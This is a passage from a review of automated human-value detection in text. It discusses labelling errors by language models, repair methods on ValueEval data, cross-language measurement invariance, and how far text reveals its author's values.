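Benevolence now appears 72 per cent more common than universalism, although the two values were equally common. If the same total number of errors were split evenly, 16.2 texts would be mislabelled in each direction and both totals would stay at 100. Labelling ten times as many texts would reduce random variation but would not remove the 72 per cent gap. Equal error rates can still distort the totals when one value is more common than the other. With 300 universalism texts and 100 benevolence texts, an error rate of 16.2 per cent both ways would move about 49 texts from universalism to benevolence and 16 the other way, making the two values look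 closer in frequency than they are.

A researcher who knows the size of a steady one-way error can correct for it. In this example, two equations relate the observed totals to the true ones, and solving them recovers 100 and 100. But error rates vary greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B took 71 per cent of the hedonism texts for stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B took 66 per cent of the stimulation texts for hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families. A correction calculated for one model could therefore make another model's results worse, and a developer who upgrades a model would have to measure the rates again.

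The prompt may explain part of the problem. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the ten values, while the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. In everyday English, "benevolence" includes kindness to strangers, but Schwartz limits it to people close to oneself. A model that relied on the everyday meaning would make the most common one-way error. Definitions are easy to add and often help. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, tried several prompts on four small models from 2024, and one-line definitions gave the best results for three of them. Ministral 8B's score, for example, rose from 0.106 with a plain request to 0.177 with definitions.

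One-way errors also distorted the broad profile of the whole collection. Openness to change accounted for about 30 per cent of the texts but about 35 per cent of the models' first guesses. Conservation accounted for 29.9 per cent of the texts and 26.9 per cent of the guesses. The models often confused universalism with benevolence, but this did not affect the broad profile because both values belong to self-transcendence. A one-way error therefore distorts a profile only when the profile counts the confused values in separate categories.

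A classifier that Milkova and Rudnev trained on labels from GPT-4 also overestimated openness to change, compared with human judgments of VKontakte posts. The two separate projects that found this bias both used Russian texts, so it may not appear in other languages.

### When the labels depend on the model

Some models find values in a text more readily than others. For *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), people from 14 language groups read summaries of novels and wrote the moral of each story. Wu and Piper then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, label the 588 morals with the ten basic values, using the same prompt for both. GPT-4o found no value in 35.9 per cent of the morals, and Gemini found none in 4.8 per cent.

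The two models still gave the same yes-or-no answer for 85.3 per cent of individual labels, a figure that also covers morals written by language models. They ranked the values similarly by frequency, with a correlation of 0.867. Wu and Piper suggest that the models may simply apply different thresholds for answering yes. If so, researchers would get much the same list of the most common values from either model. But switching models could change the answer on whether a particular moral expresses a given value.

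Gemini's extra labels were concentrated in security, self-direction and achievement, so a different threshold can't fully explain them if it is the same for every value. The models may also share a bias where they agree. Both found values more often in morals written by language models (97.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 99.9 per cent for Gemini) than in those written by people (64.1 and 95.2 per cent). The model-written morals may state values more plainly, or GPT-4o and Gemini may be responding to a familiar style. Wu and Piper had no human value labels that could show which explanation is right, and they advise against treating the models' labels as the truth.

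Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, also found that different language models interpreted values differently. They report that repeatedly revising the prompt in response to the model's errors reduced unwarranted labels and brought the model closer to expert judgment. This is the best evidence that the errors can be corrected, although the revised prompt is fitted to one model, one language and one group of experts.

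### Attempted repairs

In four studies published between January and July 2026, Yeste and Rosso tested a range of ways to correct these errors. All four studies used the *ValuesML* sentences in English translation, as prepared for the ValueEval'24 contest, and covered all 19 refined values. The task is harder than the Russian one because a sentence may express any number of values, and about half express none. Most of the experiments used versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft encoder model that is very small by current standards.

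| Repair | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold for assigning a value | 0.282 | 0.315 | Yeste and Rosso, January |
| First filter out sentences that seem to express no value | 0.316 | 0.302 | Yeste and Rosso, January |
| Average three models instead of using the best one | 0.320 | 0.332 | Yeste and Rosso, January |
| Show the whole document instead of one sentence | 0.260 | 0.285 | Yeste and Rosso, May |
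| Also add two passages explaining values | 0.285 | 0.314 | Yeste and Rosso, May |
| Then switch to a larger DeBERTa | 0.314 | 0.294 | Yeste and Rosso, May |
| Choose labels with the help of the value circle | 0.293 | 0.294 | Yeste and Rosso, July |

**Threshold tuning** gave the largest gain and required no retraining. By default, a program assigns a value only if the encoder gives it a probability above 0.5. Suppose a value occurs in one sentence out of 400, and the wording of a sentence multiplies the odds by 100. The odds rise from 1:399 to 100:399, a probability of only 20 per cent, so the program would reject the value despite strong evidence for it. Lowering the threshold to about 0.30 corrected some of these omissions, and the same change raised the score of another encoder, RoBERTa, from 0.267 to 0.309. The program kept more of the values the models had detected, although the models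 were no better at telling values apart.

The benefit of threshold tuning is less certain for broad groups of values. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, by Yeste and Rosso (2026), tuning alone took the basic model's score to 0.43 in separating values with a social focus from those with a personal focus. Yeste and Rosso credit tuning with a rise from 0.41 to 0.57, but their detailed results don't support this, because the models that reached 0.57 also had extra inputs such as emotional word lists. On openness to change versus conservation, tuning lowered the basic model's score from 0.42 to 0.38, apparently because the thresholds fitted the validation data too closely.

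Hierarchies did not reliably help. In a hierarchy, one model decides whether a sentence expresses any value, or which larger group of values it belongs to, and a second model chooses specific values only for the sentences the first passes on. The second model can't recover sentences that the first wrongly rejects. If the first passes on 80 per cent of the sentences that express a value and the second finds the value in 60 per cent of those, together they find the value in only 48 per cent.

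Hierarchies can still appear to work well during development. For one pair of broad groups, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when measured only on sentences that passed the first step, a filter that made the test easier by removing many sentences without values. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the filter.

**Ensembles**, which combine several models, gave modest but fairly dependable gains. In the February study, averaging encoders raised the score for values concerned with growth, roughly the openness and self-transcendence half of the circle, from 0.286 to 0.303. On the self-protective half, an ensemble of encoders scored 0.342, and adding Gemma 2, a language model from 2024, raised this to 0.353. Gemma alone scored at most 0.254 on that half, but it evidently made different mistakes from the encoders. Averaging reduces errors that models don't share, so it would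 do little about the confusion of universalism with benevolence, which recurred across the models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested.

**More context** helped some models and hurt others. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave models the target sentence alone, with a few surrounding sentences, or with the whole document. The whole document helped both sizes of DeBERTa, which had been trained on labelled examples, but lowered the scores of all three language models used without such training. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.215 to 0.171. An article on migration may appeal to security in one paragraph and compassion in another, and a model that has not learned to focus on the target sentence can easily label it with values from elsewhere in the article.

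**Retrieved moral knowledge** helped more consistently. The researchers wrote 58 short passages that defined the values, explained how to label them or contrasted similar ones, and a program added the two most relevant passages to each input. Scores rose by 0.013 to 0.030 for every model and amount of context. The researchers also tried adding two random passages. Gemma 3, a 2025 model that had no training on the task, gained little or nothing from these, so its improvement came from the content of the relevant passages. The smaller DeBERTa scored 0.285 without passages, 0.311 with random ones and 0.314 with relevant ones. It had apparently benefited from seeing explanations of the values during training, whether or not they were relevant to the sentence.

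The extra knowledge also introduced errors. Among the sentences whose labels changed when DeBERTa received the passages, 23 per cent became completely correct and 20 per cent stopped being correct. In one article, a minister argued that immigration was needed to maintain living standards. DeBERTa first labelled this as benevolence, but switched to the consensus label, societal security, when given the whole document and a passage on that value. The same article quoted a commissioner who admitted that the authorities had to handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa had correctly labelled this as respect for rules, but wrongly added societal security when given the passage.

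**Larger models** did not reliably do better. The larger DeBERTa was usually worse than the smaller one, and the best score for a language model not trained on the task, among models of up to 123 billion parameters, was 0.241. This comparison is weak evidence about current AI systems because the language models dated from 2024 and 2025, received no examples and used one fixed prompt. Yeste and Rosso describe the scores as a lower bound. None of the four studies tested a leading commercial model.

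The highest macro F1 over all 19 values in any of the studies was 0.332. Part of the shortfall must come from the labels, since the *ValuesML* annotators often disagreed. The shortfall was largest for values such as humility, interpersonal conformity and independence of thought. No model in the May study reached 0.18 on any of these three, even with the extra context and knowledge.

### Using the value circle to choose labels

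Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, built Schwartz's theory into the choice of labels. Ordinary programs decide on each value separately. Theirs scores whole sets of labels in three steps:

1. DeBERTa gives each value a probability, and a value gains or loses points according to how far it is above or below its threshold.
2. The program adds points for each pair of values that lie close together on the circle and subtracts points for each pair on opposite sides.
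3. It chooses the set with the highest total, so an opposing pair can still appear if the evidence for both is strong.

Macro F1 rose only from 0.2934 to 0.2943. It didn't fall largely because the researchers had ruled out settings that lowered it much in validation. The program changed the labels of 2.45 per cent of sentences and made them somewhat more consistent with Schwartz's circle, on a measure the researchers devised. Arranging the values in a random order did not have this effect, which suggests that Schwartz's order contains information a random one lacks. The practical improvement was tiny, however, as the share of false labels that were opposite to every correct one fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

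More consistent labels are not necessarily more accurate, because a text can appeal to opposing values and the program makes it harder to record both. The program also invalidates one of the tests that critics want, because finding Schwartz's circle in the output can't show that the labels are valid if the program favours labels that fit the circle.

Describing the circle in a prompt worked no better. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.243 with definitions alone and 0.240 with the circle added. With the circle, it also assigned more values per sentence (1.50 instead of 1.07), although sentences in the collection express about 0.6 on average.

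### Rare values and false alarms

Chetvergov and colleagues used texts that each expressed a value, and every value was equally common. In ordinary text, a detector also has to recognise when a value is absent, which is the correct answer for most sentences when the value is rare. Humility, for example, occurs in only 0.24 per cent of the *ValuesML* sentences.

Suppose a value occurs in 0.2 per cent of sentences, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the true cases while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 sentences:

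- 200 express the value, and the detector finds 180 of them.
- 99,800 don't express it, and the detector flags 4,990 of them.
- The detector raises 5,170 alarms, of which 180 are correct.

180 ÷ 5,170 ≈ 3.5 per cent

On a test set where the value occurs in 10 per cent of texts, as in the Russian study, two thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct, because the value is more common there. For half its alarms to be correct in the 100,000 sentences, it could flag no more than about 0.18 per cent of the sentences without the value. A stricter threshold might achieve that, but it would probably miss many true cases.

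A researcher also cannot easily correct the total afterwards, because subtracting the expected false alarms gives the right answer only if the false-alarm rate is known precisely. If the researcher assumes a rate of 5 per cent, the corrected estimate is below zero when the true rate is 4.5 per cent and about four times too high when it is 5.5 per cent. Measuring the rate that precisely would require people to label a very large number of sentences, and the result might not hold for other kinds of text.

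Checking the flagged sentences by hand is more practical. Someone who read only those 5,170 sentences would find 180 of the 200 true cases and skip almost 95 per cent of the text. An AI system that acted on every flagged sentence without such a check would be wrong about 96 times out of 100. Milkova and Rudnev also use human judgment selectively. In their March study, they kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgment of whether a post expressed any value unless every crowdworker who read it said it did not. In June they reported using the model's recurring errors to decide which labels experts should check.

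## Whether value inference carries over to other genres, languages and cultures

Researchers can correct a model's errors only if they know its error rates, and those rates can change on a new kind of text. Most tests of value detectors use texts from the same sources as the training data. A model trained on short policy arguments may do worse on sermons, editorials or Turkish party manifestos, and a user without labelled examples of those texts could not tell.

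### From policy arguments to sermons and editorials

To test whether value inference carries over to other kinds of text, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha and 80 from New York Times editorials out of the ValueEval'23 training data. The Nahj al-Balagha is a collection of sermons, letters and sayings that tradition attributes to the early Islamic leader Ali ibn Abi Talib, and the editorials were about epidemics and vaccination. "Adam Smith", the ensemble of encoders that won the contest, scored 0.56 on the main test set, 0.34 on the religious text and 0.25 on the editorials. Its lead over BERT, a simpler system, shrank from 0.14 on the main test set to 0.01 on the editorials.

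The following year, the organisers ran the same ensemble, without retraining, on the news articles and party manifestos of a new contest, ValueEval'24. It scored 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a plain BERT model trained on the new data (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of Touché 2024*).

These falls partly reflect how rare the values were. F1 drops when there is less to find, even if a detector recognises values as well as before. On the main test set, a value category applied to 15 per cent of arguments on average. Adam Smith found 62 per cent of the true labels, and 51 per cent of the labels it assigned were correct. In 10,000 decisions with 1,500 true labels, that means 930 correct labels and about 890 false ones, or a false alarm in 10.5 per cent of the cases where the value was absent. In the Nahj al-Balagha, the average category applied to only 7 per cent of arguments.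 With the same error rates, 10,000 decisions would give:

- 0.62 × 700 = 434 correct labels
- 0.105 × 9,300 ≈ 977 false labels
- F1 = 2 × 434 ÷ (700 + 434 + 977) ≈ 0.41

| Test set | How often a value applies, on average | F1 expected from rarity alone | Adam Smith's actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueEval'23, main test set | 15% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 7% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| New York Times editorials | 8% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
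| ValueEval'24 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The estimates are rough because they treat all values as equally common. Still, they suggest that rarity explains most of the fall on the religious text and in ValueEval'24, but less than half of the fall on the editorials. The score for the editorials is also the least certain because it is based on only 80 arguments from 12 articles.

Differences in labelling habits probably account for some of what remains. In ValueEval'23, each argument had about three value categories on average in the crowdworkers' consensus labels, whereas the experts who labelled ValueEval'24 assigned about 0.6 per sentence. A model trained on generous labels will assign too many by a stricter standard, even if it interprets the new texts well.

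Teams tested GPT-4o on both contests' tasks without fine-tuning it. It scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on the 2023 arguments, in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and 0.25 in ValueEval'24. The prompts differed, but its score also fell by more than half, so much of the drop must come from the new task being harder rather than from models failing to transfer what they learned in training.

Kiesel and colleagues also attribute the lower scores mainly to rarer values. They compared the best score for each value in the two contests and found especially large gaps for both kinds of self-direction, personal security, interpersonal conformity and humility. They suggest that news articles and manifestos probably express these values very differently from short arguments, and conclude that value detectors are not yet robust across genres. This is a sensible warning to users, but the comparison can't isolate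 the effect of genre because the annotators, their instructions and the length of the texts also changed.

### ValueEval'24

The contest used the *ValuesML* sentences in all nine languages. The first task was to identify which of the 19 refined values each sentence referred to, and the second was to determine whether the sentence presented a given value as attained or constrained. The nine participating teams could use the original texts or machine translations into English.

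| System | Language of the texts | Macro F1 on 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| "Hierocles of Alexandria" (winner) | Original languages | 0.39 |
| "Arthur Schopenhauer" | Original languages | 0.35 |
| "Philo of Alexandria" | English translation | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | English translation | 0.25 |
| BERT | English translation | 0.24 |
| "Adam Smith", not retrained | English translation | 0.20 |
| Random guessing | English translation | 0.06 |

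The winning team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-xl, a large encoder trained on text in many languages. For each sentence, the encoder also received the two preceding sentences and the values it had already predicted for them. The model never correctly identified humility, the rarest value. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.15 on humility, presumably because it relied on a definition and didn't need examples.

The GPT-4o entry also shows that a convenient test set can be misleading. In *Eric Fromm at Touché*, Mishra and Morren (2024) first tried their prompts on sentences chosen so that each value was present about half the time. GPT-4o scored 0.48 on these and 0.25 on the real test set. GPT-3.5, with a few examples and a separate question for each value, fell from 0.63 to 0.23, although the run for one value was not quite finished. Mishra and Morren think the most likely reason is that values and words were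 distributed very differently in the two sets. Llama 3 70B had the best score on the balanced sentences, 0.70, but they had no time to run it on the full test set.

The second task was much easier. The best systems scored 0.83 at telling whether a known value was attained or constrained, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. The GPT-4o team didn't attempt this task but still scored 0.70, probably because its submission favoured "attained", the more common answer. Reading the sentence therefore helped less than the comparison with random guessing implies. The result is still encouraging for anyone who already knows an article is about security and wants to know whether the writer thinks security has improved.

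Later work on the same sentences has not clearly improved the results. The best score in Yeste and Rosso's 2026 studies was 0.332, but they used only English translations and no leading commercial model, so the 2024 record may be a poor guide to what current systems could achieve.

### Does translation lose the values?

The winning model in ValueEval'24 was bigger than the team's other models, and its size probably mattered more than its access to the texts in their original languages. The two leading teams both worked with the originals, which might suggest that translation into English destroys some of the evidence. However, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) also reports scores for smaller models that the winning team trained with the same method. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.35 on the original texts, and the large version of RoBERTa, its English counterpart, scored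 0.37 on the translations.

In their January study, Yeste and Rosso checked the effect of translation more directly by dividing the English test set according to each text's original language. They used DeBERTa with a tuned threshold. The table compares its scores with the share of sentences that express any value, according to the *ValuesML* labels for the whole collection.

| Original language | Sentences with any value | DeBERTa's macro F1 on the English version |
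|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 85.9% | 0.361 |
| Greek | 61.5% | 0.333 |
| Turkish | 47.3% | 0.310 |
| German | 53.3% | 0.291 |
| Bulgarian | 64.1% | 0.291 |
| French | 30.4% | 0.264 |
| Dutch | 36.6% | 0.262 |
| English (not translated) | 30.6% | 0.254 |
| Italian | 63.2% | 0.231 |

The texts written in English, which needed no translation, were among the hardest. DeBERTa scored an F1 of 0.254 on them and 0.320 on translated sentences. But the English texts contained fewer values, and F1 is lower when values are rarer. When Yeste and Rosso compared the English sentences with samples of translated sentences that contained a similar number of values, the translated ones scored slightly lower, by 0.001 to 0.032 across three training runs, but they found no evidence that translation made detection worse.

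DeBERTa did worst on the Italian texts, even though they were rich in values and their annotators agreed with one another fairly well, so rarity doesn't explain the whole table. Each language also had its own newspapers, topics and team of annotators, and the table can't show which of these caused the differences in performance.

All nine languages were also in the training data. The results show that one model can handle several languages after training on each of them, which is a weaker finding than transfer to a new language. Yeste and Rosso also leave transfer between datasets to future work, partly because the datasets' labels don't correspond one to one.

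### Measurement invariance

A detector that works in every language may still not support comparisons between languages. A psychologist who wants to know whether Greeks value tradition more than Germans needs a questionnaire whose scores mean the same thing in both countries. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the statistician William Meredith's formal definition of this requirement: among people with the same level of a trait, the distribution of scores must not depend on which group they belong to.

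A simple model of how someone answers one item on a value inventory is:

score = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much the person actually cares about something, such as tradition. The loading is how much the score rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept is the expected score when the value is zero. It includes anything that raises or lowers everyone's answers, such as a translation that makes an item sound more appealing or a local habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements.

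Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same values in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and allows researchers to compare relationships, such as whether valuing tradition is more strongly associated with being religious in one country than in another. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare the groups' average scores.

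Suppose that people in two countries care about tradition equally, at 3 points on average. The loading is 0.8 in both countries, but the intercept is 1.0 in the first and 1.6 in the second, where it is embarrassing to disagree with a statement in praise of tradition:

first country: 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4

second country: 1.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0

The second country appears 0.6 points more traditional, although there is no real difference. Within each country, someone who cares one point more about tradition still scores 0.8 higher, so researchers can safely study how tradition relates to age or voting. If the loading in the second country were only 0.4, those relationships would look different too.

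The value inventories have usually reached metric invariance, which lets researchers compare relationships across countries, but not scalar invariance, which they need to compare average scores. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz found in 2008 that this was generally the case for the European Social Survey, and the same is true of the revised questionnaire. More lenient statistical methods, known as alignment and approximate invariance, tolerate small differences between groups instead of requiring exact equality. They make more comparisons possible, but only when the remaining differences are small or confined to a few items.

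### The same equation for text labels

A detector that counts how often a value appears follows almost the same equation as a questionnaire item. The number of sentences it flags depends on its recall and on its false-alarm rate, the share of sentences without the value that it flags by mistake:

share flagged = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × true share

The false-alarm rate acts as the intercept, and recall minus the false-alarm rate acts as the loading. Researchers can compare averages between the two groups of texts only if each of these quantities is the same in both groups.

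Suppose that 10 per cent of sentences appeal to tradition in the newspapers of two countries, and that a detector finds 80 per cent of these in both. Its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent in the first country and 6 per cent in the second, perhaps because the second country's newspapers often mention churches for other reasons:

first country: 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.10 = 9.8 per cent

second country: 0.06 + 0.74 × 0.10 = 13.4 per cent

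The second country's press appears to appeal to tradition over a third more often than the first's, when there is no difference at all.

A detector can have the same F1 score in two languages and still overestimate how often a value appears in one and underestimate it in the other. For example, a detector with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 in one language, and a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 in another, has an F1 of 0.62 in both. If 10 per cent of sentences in each language express the value, it flags 16 per cent of sentences in the first and about 6 per cent in the second.

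Published F1 scores by language therefore don't test invariance, and the closest evidence comes from studies of a different question. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave language models political questionnaires in English, Spanish and French. When the language changed from English, four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed order, depending on the language and the political dimension. Independent translations of the questionnaire produced broadly the same pattern. The study measured the models' own answers, not their labels for other people's texts, but it shows that changing the language can alter how models rank against each other.

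### Why Hebrew texts seem to contain more values than French ones

In *ValuesML*, annotators found values in 85.9 per cent of Hebrew sentences but only 30.4 per cent of French ones. Israeli politics may involve more appeals to values, but Scharfbillig and colleagues also mention other possible explanations, including differences in media coverage, conventions of public debate and how readily annotators identified values.

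One possible cause is the choice of texts, since each language team selected its own. The Hebrew team had to collect an extra batch because so many of its first articles were off topic. A larger share of the Hebrew articles were about defence (22 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of the French ones), but this can't account for much of the gap. Even if every sentence in the Hebrew defence articles expressed a value and all the other Hebrew texts matched the French rate, the total would be only about 46 per cent. Party manifestos, which usually express more values than news, made up a similar share of both collections.

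Annotators' habits more plausibly explain a gap this large. One team may have marked faint allusions that another ignored, or highlighted longer passages, which matters because every sentence in a highlighted passage received its label. High agreement within a team would not reveal such habits, since colleagues who share a low threshold for applying a label agree with one another.

If the Hebrew team was simply readier to mark values of every kind, comparing each value's share of all the labels would remove the effect. Some of the differences then look very different:

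| Value | Per 1,000 Hebrew sentences | Per 1,000 French sentences | Share of Hebrew labels | Share of French labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (societal) | 170 | 65 | 18% | 19% |
| Universalism (concern) | 80 | 38 | 9% | 11% |
| Power (dominance) | 122 | 24 | 13% | 7% |

Per sentence, the Hebrew texts appeal to the security of society more than twice as often as the French ones, but the two are almost equal when these appeals are measured as a share of all labels. The difference in concern for others reverses direction between the two measures. Dominance is more prominent in the Hebrew texts by both measures, so it is the most likely here to reflect a real difference, although the choice of articles could still explain it.

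Using shares doesn't help when a team has a labelling habit that affects only one value. Greek annotators marked interpersonal conformity, the wish not to upset or harm others, in 46 of every 1,000 sentences, nearly three times the rate of any other team. The sentences they marked include one about a trade agreement between Ukraine and the United Kingdom and one about an American official's call for Turkey to ease tensions. German annotators, by contrast, labelled a proposal to bring the Russian and Ukrainian leaders together as tolerance. Greek newspapers may report more diplomacy, or the Greek team may have developed its own way of labelling it. A model trained on these labels could reproduce such a habit as if it were a feature of Greek culture.

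*Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies bias scores in several languages, suggests that researchers should measure how much the same procedure's results vary within one language before attributing a difference to language. To do this for value labels, two teams could independently label the same French articles. If one found values in 30 per cent of sentences and the other in 50 per cent, a 20-point gap between countries would be very weak evidence that the countries differ.

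### One value, different actions

People who share a value may express it through different actions, which psychologists call instantiations of the value. In research by Hanel and colleagues, Brazilians linked protecting the environment with saving water, while Britons linked it with recycling. The research suggests that instantiations vary between cultures and political groups even when people understand the value itself in much the same way.

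Value inventories largely avoid this difficulty. Respondents rate how important it is to protect nature, for example, and can think of whatever that involves where they live. But a text often mentions only the action, so the reader has to work out the goal behind it. So evidence that inventories measure the same values in many countries doesn't carry over to labels for text, even if the labels have the same names.

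A detector trained mainly on British articles might learn that recycling signals concern for nature, but treat a Brazilian family's efforts to save water as thrift. If it detected 80 per cent of British expressions of concern for nature and 50 per cent of Brazilian ones, Brazilians would seem much less concerned than equally concerned Britons. Large language models are trained on far more varied text and may well make the right connection, but users can't assume they will do so for less familiar practices.

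Annotators can miss these connections too. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues included arguments from India, from the Chinese website Zhihu and from the Nahj al-Balagha, a religious text, but Western annotators labelled all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators may have misread values that the texts only implied. The annotators linked "be just" to 25 per cent of the American arguments but to fewer than 3 per cent of those from the Nahj al-Balagha, and they linked none of the latter to "be respecting traditions". The arguments may appeal to other things, but the annotators were reading short English extracts, which the researchers had translated from a Farsi version of an Arabic original, and someone who had grown up with the book might see more in them.

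The same doubt applies to apparently good results. BERT scored 0.39 on the 100 Chinese arguments, close to its 0.41 on the main validation set. This shows that the model could predict how Western readers would interpret edited English versions of Chinese arguments. Chinese readers might have chosen different labels, in which case the model's predictions and the labels used to test them would be wrong in the same way.

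### How far the gap can be narrowed

Kiesel and colleagues point out that researchers have replicated Schwartz's system of values in over 200 samples from 80 countries, so a detector's labels name goals that people almost everywhere recognise. The same labels are therefore likely to be usable in many cultures, but a detector may not apply them equally well in each. Cultures that share a structure of values can still differ in how strongly a given statement reflects a value (its loading) and in how readily people endorse that statement when they hold the value equally strongly (its intercept).

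Multilingual models and machine translation seem to have made language a smaller obstacle to inferring values. In the nine languages of *ValuesML*, model size mattered more than whether the text was original or translated. The remaining problems have more to do with what people write about, how they express it and who labels it. All nine languages have large written literatures and established news media, so less widely spoken languages could be harder.

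Local calibration is the most practical remedy. Researchers label a sample of texts from each group, measure the detector's recall and false-alarm rate there, and solve the equation for the true share. In the newspaper example, the second country's 13.4 per cent becomes:

true share = (0.134 − 0.06) ÷ (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.10

With 1,000 locally labelled sentences, chance errors in the two rates would make this estimate uncertain by about plus or minus two percentage points. That is accurate enough for a value found in a tenth of all sentences, but useless for one as rare as humility.

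Calibration adjusts the detector to match local annotators, so it also reproduces differences between annotation teams. If a Hebrew team marks values more readily than a French team, even a perfectly calibrated detector will mark them more readily in Hebrew texts. To compare the two countries, researchers would also need both teams to label some of the same texts, ideally including texts from each country. Comparisons within one country are easier. A researcher who wants to know whether Israeli newspapers appealed to security more in 2023 than in 2019 can use one team's standard throughout and only needs to check that the detector's error rates stayed the same.

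## Whether the values in a text are those its author holds

A label that every reader accepts can still be wrong about the author's values. For example, a speechwriter may fill a draft with appeals to tradition because the politician who will deliver it is courting traditional voters. The label "tradition" would then fit the speech but might not fit the speechwriter. To find out how often the values in a text differ from its author's, researchers need information about the author from outside the text, and most have used a value inventory. Their results therefore depend on both how well the inventory works and how much the text reveals.

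### Essays and Facebook posts

In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people wrote a second essay about what they had done in the past week and completed the Schwartz Value Survey. A program then grouped words that tended to occur in the same essays into themes. It found 16 themes in the values essays, such as religion, honesty and work, and 27 in the essays about behaviour, such as chores and gaming. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

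The themes matched the survey answers poorly. Religious words correlated with the value of tradition at 0.2 or higher, but most correlations between themes and values were below 0.1. Among 1,260 Facebook users who had also taken the survey, posts matched answers even less closely.

Boyd and colleagues blame the survey, and give the example of a person they call Participant Z. They thought this person's survey scores showed no strong values, but the essay scored 4.76 per cent for work, over four times the average. The essay is only 84 words long, so that score comes from four words, which appear to be "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in "hoping for the best". The example shows how little evidence a short text contains, even when its author is trying to describe their values.

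In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) used their word list for Schwartz's ten basic values to analyse the same essays and an overlapping set of Facebook users. The comparison is more direct because the survey covers the same values as the list.

| Comparison of word list and survey | Essays | Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Values with a statistically significant correlation | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
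| Size of those correlations | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Correlation for openness to change | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Correlation for self-transcendence | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average match with a person's whole profile | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| The same, after removing the typical profile | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last two rows compare all ten text scores with all ten survey scores for one person at a time. Most people rank benevolence high and power low, so even a stranger's posts would partly match your survey answers. Removing this typical profile leaves the part of the match that is specific to the person, which was only 0.10 on Facebook. For comparison, Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite a study in which people's descriptions of the values of someone close to them matched that person's own answers at 0.80, or 0.66 with the typical profile removed.

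A correlation of 0.16 is of little use for judging an individual. If scores follow a bell curve, someone whose posts score above average on a value will also score above average on the survey about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At 0.31, the best result for the essays, the figure is 60 in 100.

Use of words for power, security and conformity did not correlate with survey scores for those values in either sample. On Facebook, people who used many words for these three values tended to score high on self-direction, and the same was true of power and security in the essays. Use of benevolence words correlated with conformity scores in both samples. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that talking about power is a sign of independence, because people disapprove of such talk, and that talking about kindness can be a sign of wanting to fit in. They thought of this explanation after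 seeing the results, but if it is right, a text can be evidence that its author holds values other than those it is labelled with.

Counting words is a crude method, and the list includes both "safe" and "danger" as signs of concern for security. A language model should be able to identify values more accurately.

### Predicting questionnaire answers from conversations

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a model could fill in a values questionnaire for a person after reading their conversations. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for several weeks with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The researchers instructed Day to act like a curious friend, without mentioning values. Each participant sent it an average of 159 messages, about topics such as work, food, games and relationships. A language model then answered the 57-item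 portrait questionnaire on each person's behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58 across the 19 refined values, far higher than with the word list. The model gave the same answer as the person 30.1 per cent of the time, and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6 per cent of the time. It tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

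These figures should be compared with a baseline. Two people who answered at random would be within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time. Someone who always guessed 5 would be within one point whenever the true answer was 4, 5 or 6, which is common because people endorse most of the values on the questionnaire. Much of the 0.58 correlation may also reflect how people typically rank the values. A model told only that the participants were in their twenties could rank benevolence above power for all of them and often be right. With only 20 participants, any estimate of how well the model distinguishes between them would be rough anyway.

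Yun and colleagues also report that the model's answers were slightly more consistent than the participants' own, with a median reliability of 0.78 compared with 0.72. This is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that classifies someone as ambitious will answer all three achievement items accordingly, whether or not that is correct.

The individual cases are more informative than the averages. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model answered 2 on his behalf because the subject had never come up, which it treated as indifference. When the participant read the model's reasoning, he began to agree with it. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own. For another participant, the model correctly inferred a 5 on the same item from his interest in strategy games, AI risk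 and law school, although he had never discussed national security either.

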